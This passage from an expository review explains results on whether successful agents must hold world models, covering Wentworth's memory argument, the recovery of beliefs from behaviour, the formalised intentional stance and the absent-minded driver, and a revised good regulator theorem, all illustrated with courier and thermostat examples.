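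No bounded agent could store such a table for long goals, because the number of composite goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. Wentworth gives conditions under which limited memory forces an agent to store something closer to a real model. Suppose a courier hears a report on the bridges in the morning, learns the delivery address at noon, and keeps only a short note in between. The note only has to name a road if there is just one possible address, but with many possible addresses it has to include everything about the bridges that might affect the route.

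Wentworth calls the set of later tasks rich enough if any two reports that imply different probabilities for the bridges also imply different best routes to at least one address. The shortest note that always allows the best choice then differs between two reports exactly when they imply different probabilities. The note therefore contains the same information as a list of those probabilities, though possibly in code. This applies to an agent that always chooses optimally and uses as little memory as possible. A real agent may accept some bad routes to save memory, and its note can then leave out more.

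The recovered model also combines an agent's beliefs with its calculations. Say a courier correctly believes that p is 0.3 but miscalculates and expects 40 vans from 100 requests. It switches at 40, so the observer estimates p as 0.4. This courier does badly, because when k is 39 it turns right and succeeds only about 2% of the time. A second courier might believe that p is 0.4 but make the opposite mistake and expect 30 vans. It switches at the right point and succeeds, so the observer recovers the correct probability even though the courier has both the probability and the arithmetic wrong. Success on these goals limits the combined effect of an agent's errors but allows errors that cancel out.

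Richens and colleagues also consider an agent that does well according to its own model, whether or not that model is true. The same method then recovers the agent's model within the same margin of error. But this version of the result assumes that the agent has a model.

### Attributing beliefs from behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed explaining a system's behaviour by treating the system as if it had beliefs and goals, an approach he called the intentional stance. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) gives a mathematical version. An observer may attribute beliefs and a goal to a system if its behaviour would give it the best possible chance of achieving the goal in a world that matched those beliefs, even if the real world is quite different.

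By this standard, an observer can attribute beliefs to anything. If a system's behaviour isn't random, the observer can attribute to it the belief that acting any other way would leave it no chance of success. Many other attributions usually fit the same behaviour, and McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework offers no way to tell which are better.

McGregor and colleagues prove that when an agent without cognitive limits gets new information, an observer can always update the attributed beliefs by Bayes' rule, provided that the update also assumes the agent hasn't yet succeeded. Suppose an agent has to succeed at least once. With probability 0.9 it has already done so without noticing, and is now in a place where action A would bring a second success. Otherwise it hasn't succeeded yet, and is in a place where only action B works. The agent should choose B, because its choice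 matters only in that case. To an observer, the agent seems sure that it is in the second place, although the first is nine times as likely.

This kind of updating can fail when memory is limited. McGregor and colleagues show this with a version of the absent-minded driver problem. In a simple form, the driver has to go straight at the first junction and turn at the second, but the junctions look alike and the driver can't remember passing one. Always turning fails, and so does always going straight. Tossing a coin at each junction works one time in four, which is the best the driver can do. If the driver updated its beliefs after the first junction, it would believe it was at the second, where it should certainly turn. But it still tosses a coin, so the beliefs that explained its first choice don't, once updated, explain its second.

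Updating works for bounded agents if their limits let them follow one permitted policy until a particular history occurs and then switch to another. The absent-minded driver can't do this because it doesn't remember the history.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, use a similar approach to repair Conant and Ashby's theorem. Suppose a thermostat has to keep a room between 19 and 25 degrees. An observer lists the combinations of thermostat state and room state from which the temperature never leaves this range. The observer then attributes to the thermostat, in each of its states, the belief that the room is in one of the states listed with that thermostat state. These beliefs update consistently as readings arrive, and they always imply that the thermostat is achieving its goal. Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can attribute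 such beliefs to every successful regulator.

The attributed beliefs may still be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so it has only one belief, which never changes. Virgo and colleagues therefore don't share Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designers have to start by building a model. Their method also can't reveal mistakes. If the system starts in one of the listed combinations, the attributed beliefs are true by construction, even if an engineer might find errors by opening the machine.

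### Errors that success leaves room for

An agent can be wrong about anything its goals don't depend on. The 2025 theorem requires a complete model only because the agent must be good at goals involving every state and action. An observer uses goals about vans to recover the probability of getting one, so a courier that is reliable only at those goals may be badly wrong about ferries. It may also be wrong about details the list of states leaves out, such as who built the depot.

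The theorem also gives only a weak bound for agents that can't correct their mistakes. The failure rate δ compares an agent with the best possible policy, however much computing that policy would take. Suppose an agent's chance of completing each sub-goal is nine-tenths of the best possible, and it can't recover from a failure. Then 1 − δ is 0.9^d at depth d. For p = 0.5, the bound on the error never falls below about 0.40, and it rises beyond depth 11.

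A courier that can turn back at dead ends doesn't have this problem, because wrong arithmetic about roads only delays it. To do well at the goals about vans, it still has to choose the right first turn, which requires the right combination of beliefs and arithmetic about vans.

The theorems therefore limit logical errors only where a goal depends on the answer. Suppose a gate opens when the agent enters the factors of a large number, and shuts for good after one wrong entry. An agent that reliably gets through must somehow produce the right factors. If wrong entries do no harm, the agent can try one pair after another until the gate opens, without knowing any arithmetic.

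Attributing beliefs from behaviour doesn't help find these errors. McGregor and colleagues give the example of someone who believes there are seven biscuits in a jar but not that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. Both beliefs are true in exactly the same worlds, so the framework can't attribute one without the other. They suspect that telling the two apart would take significant additional machinery, and suggest that the distinction matters for explaining an agent's delays and errors.
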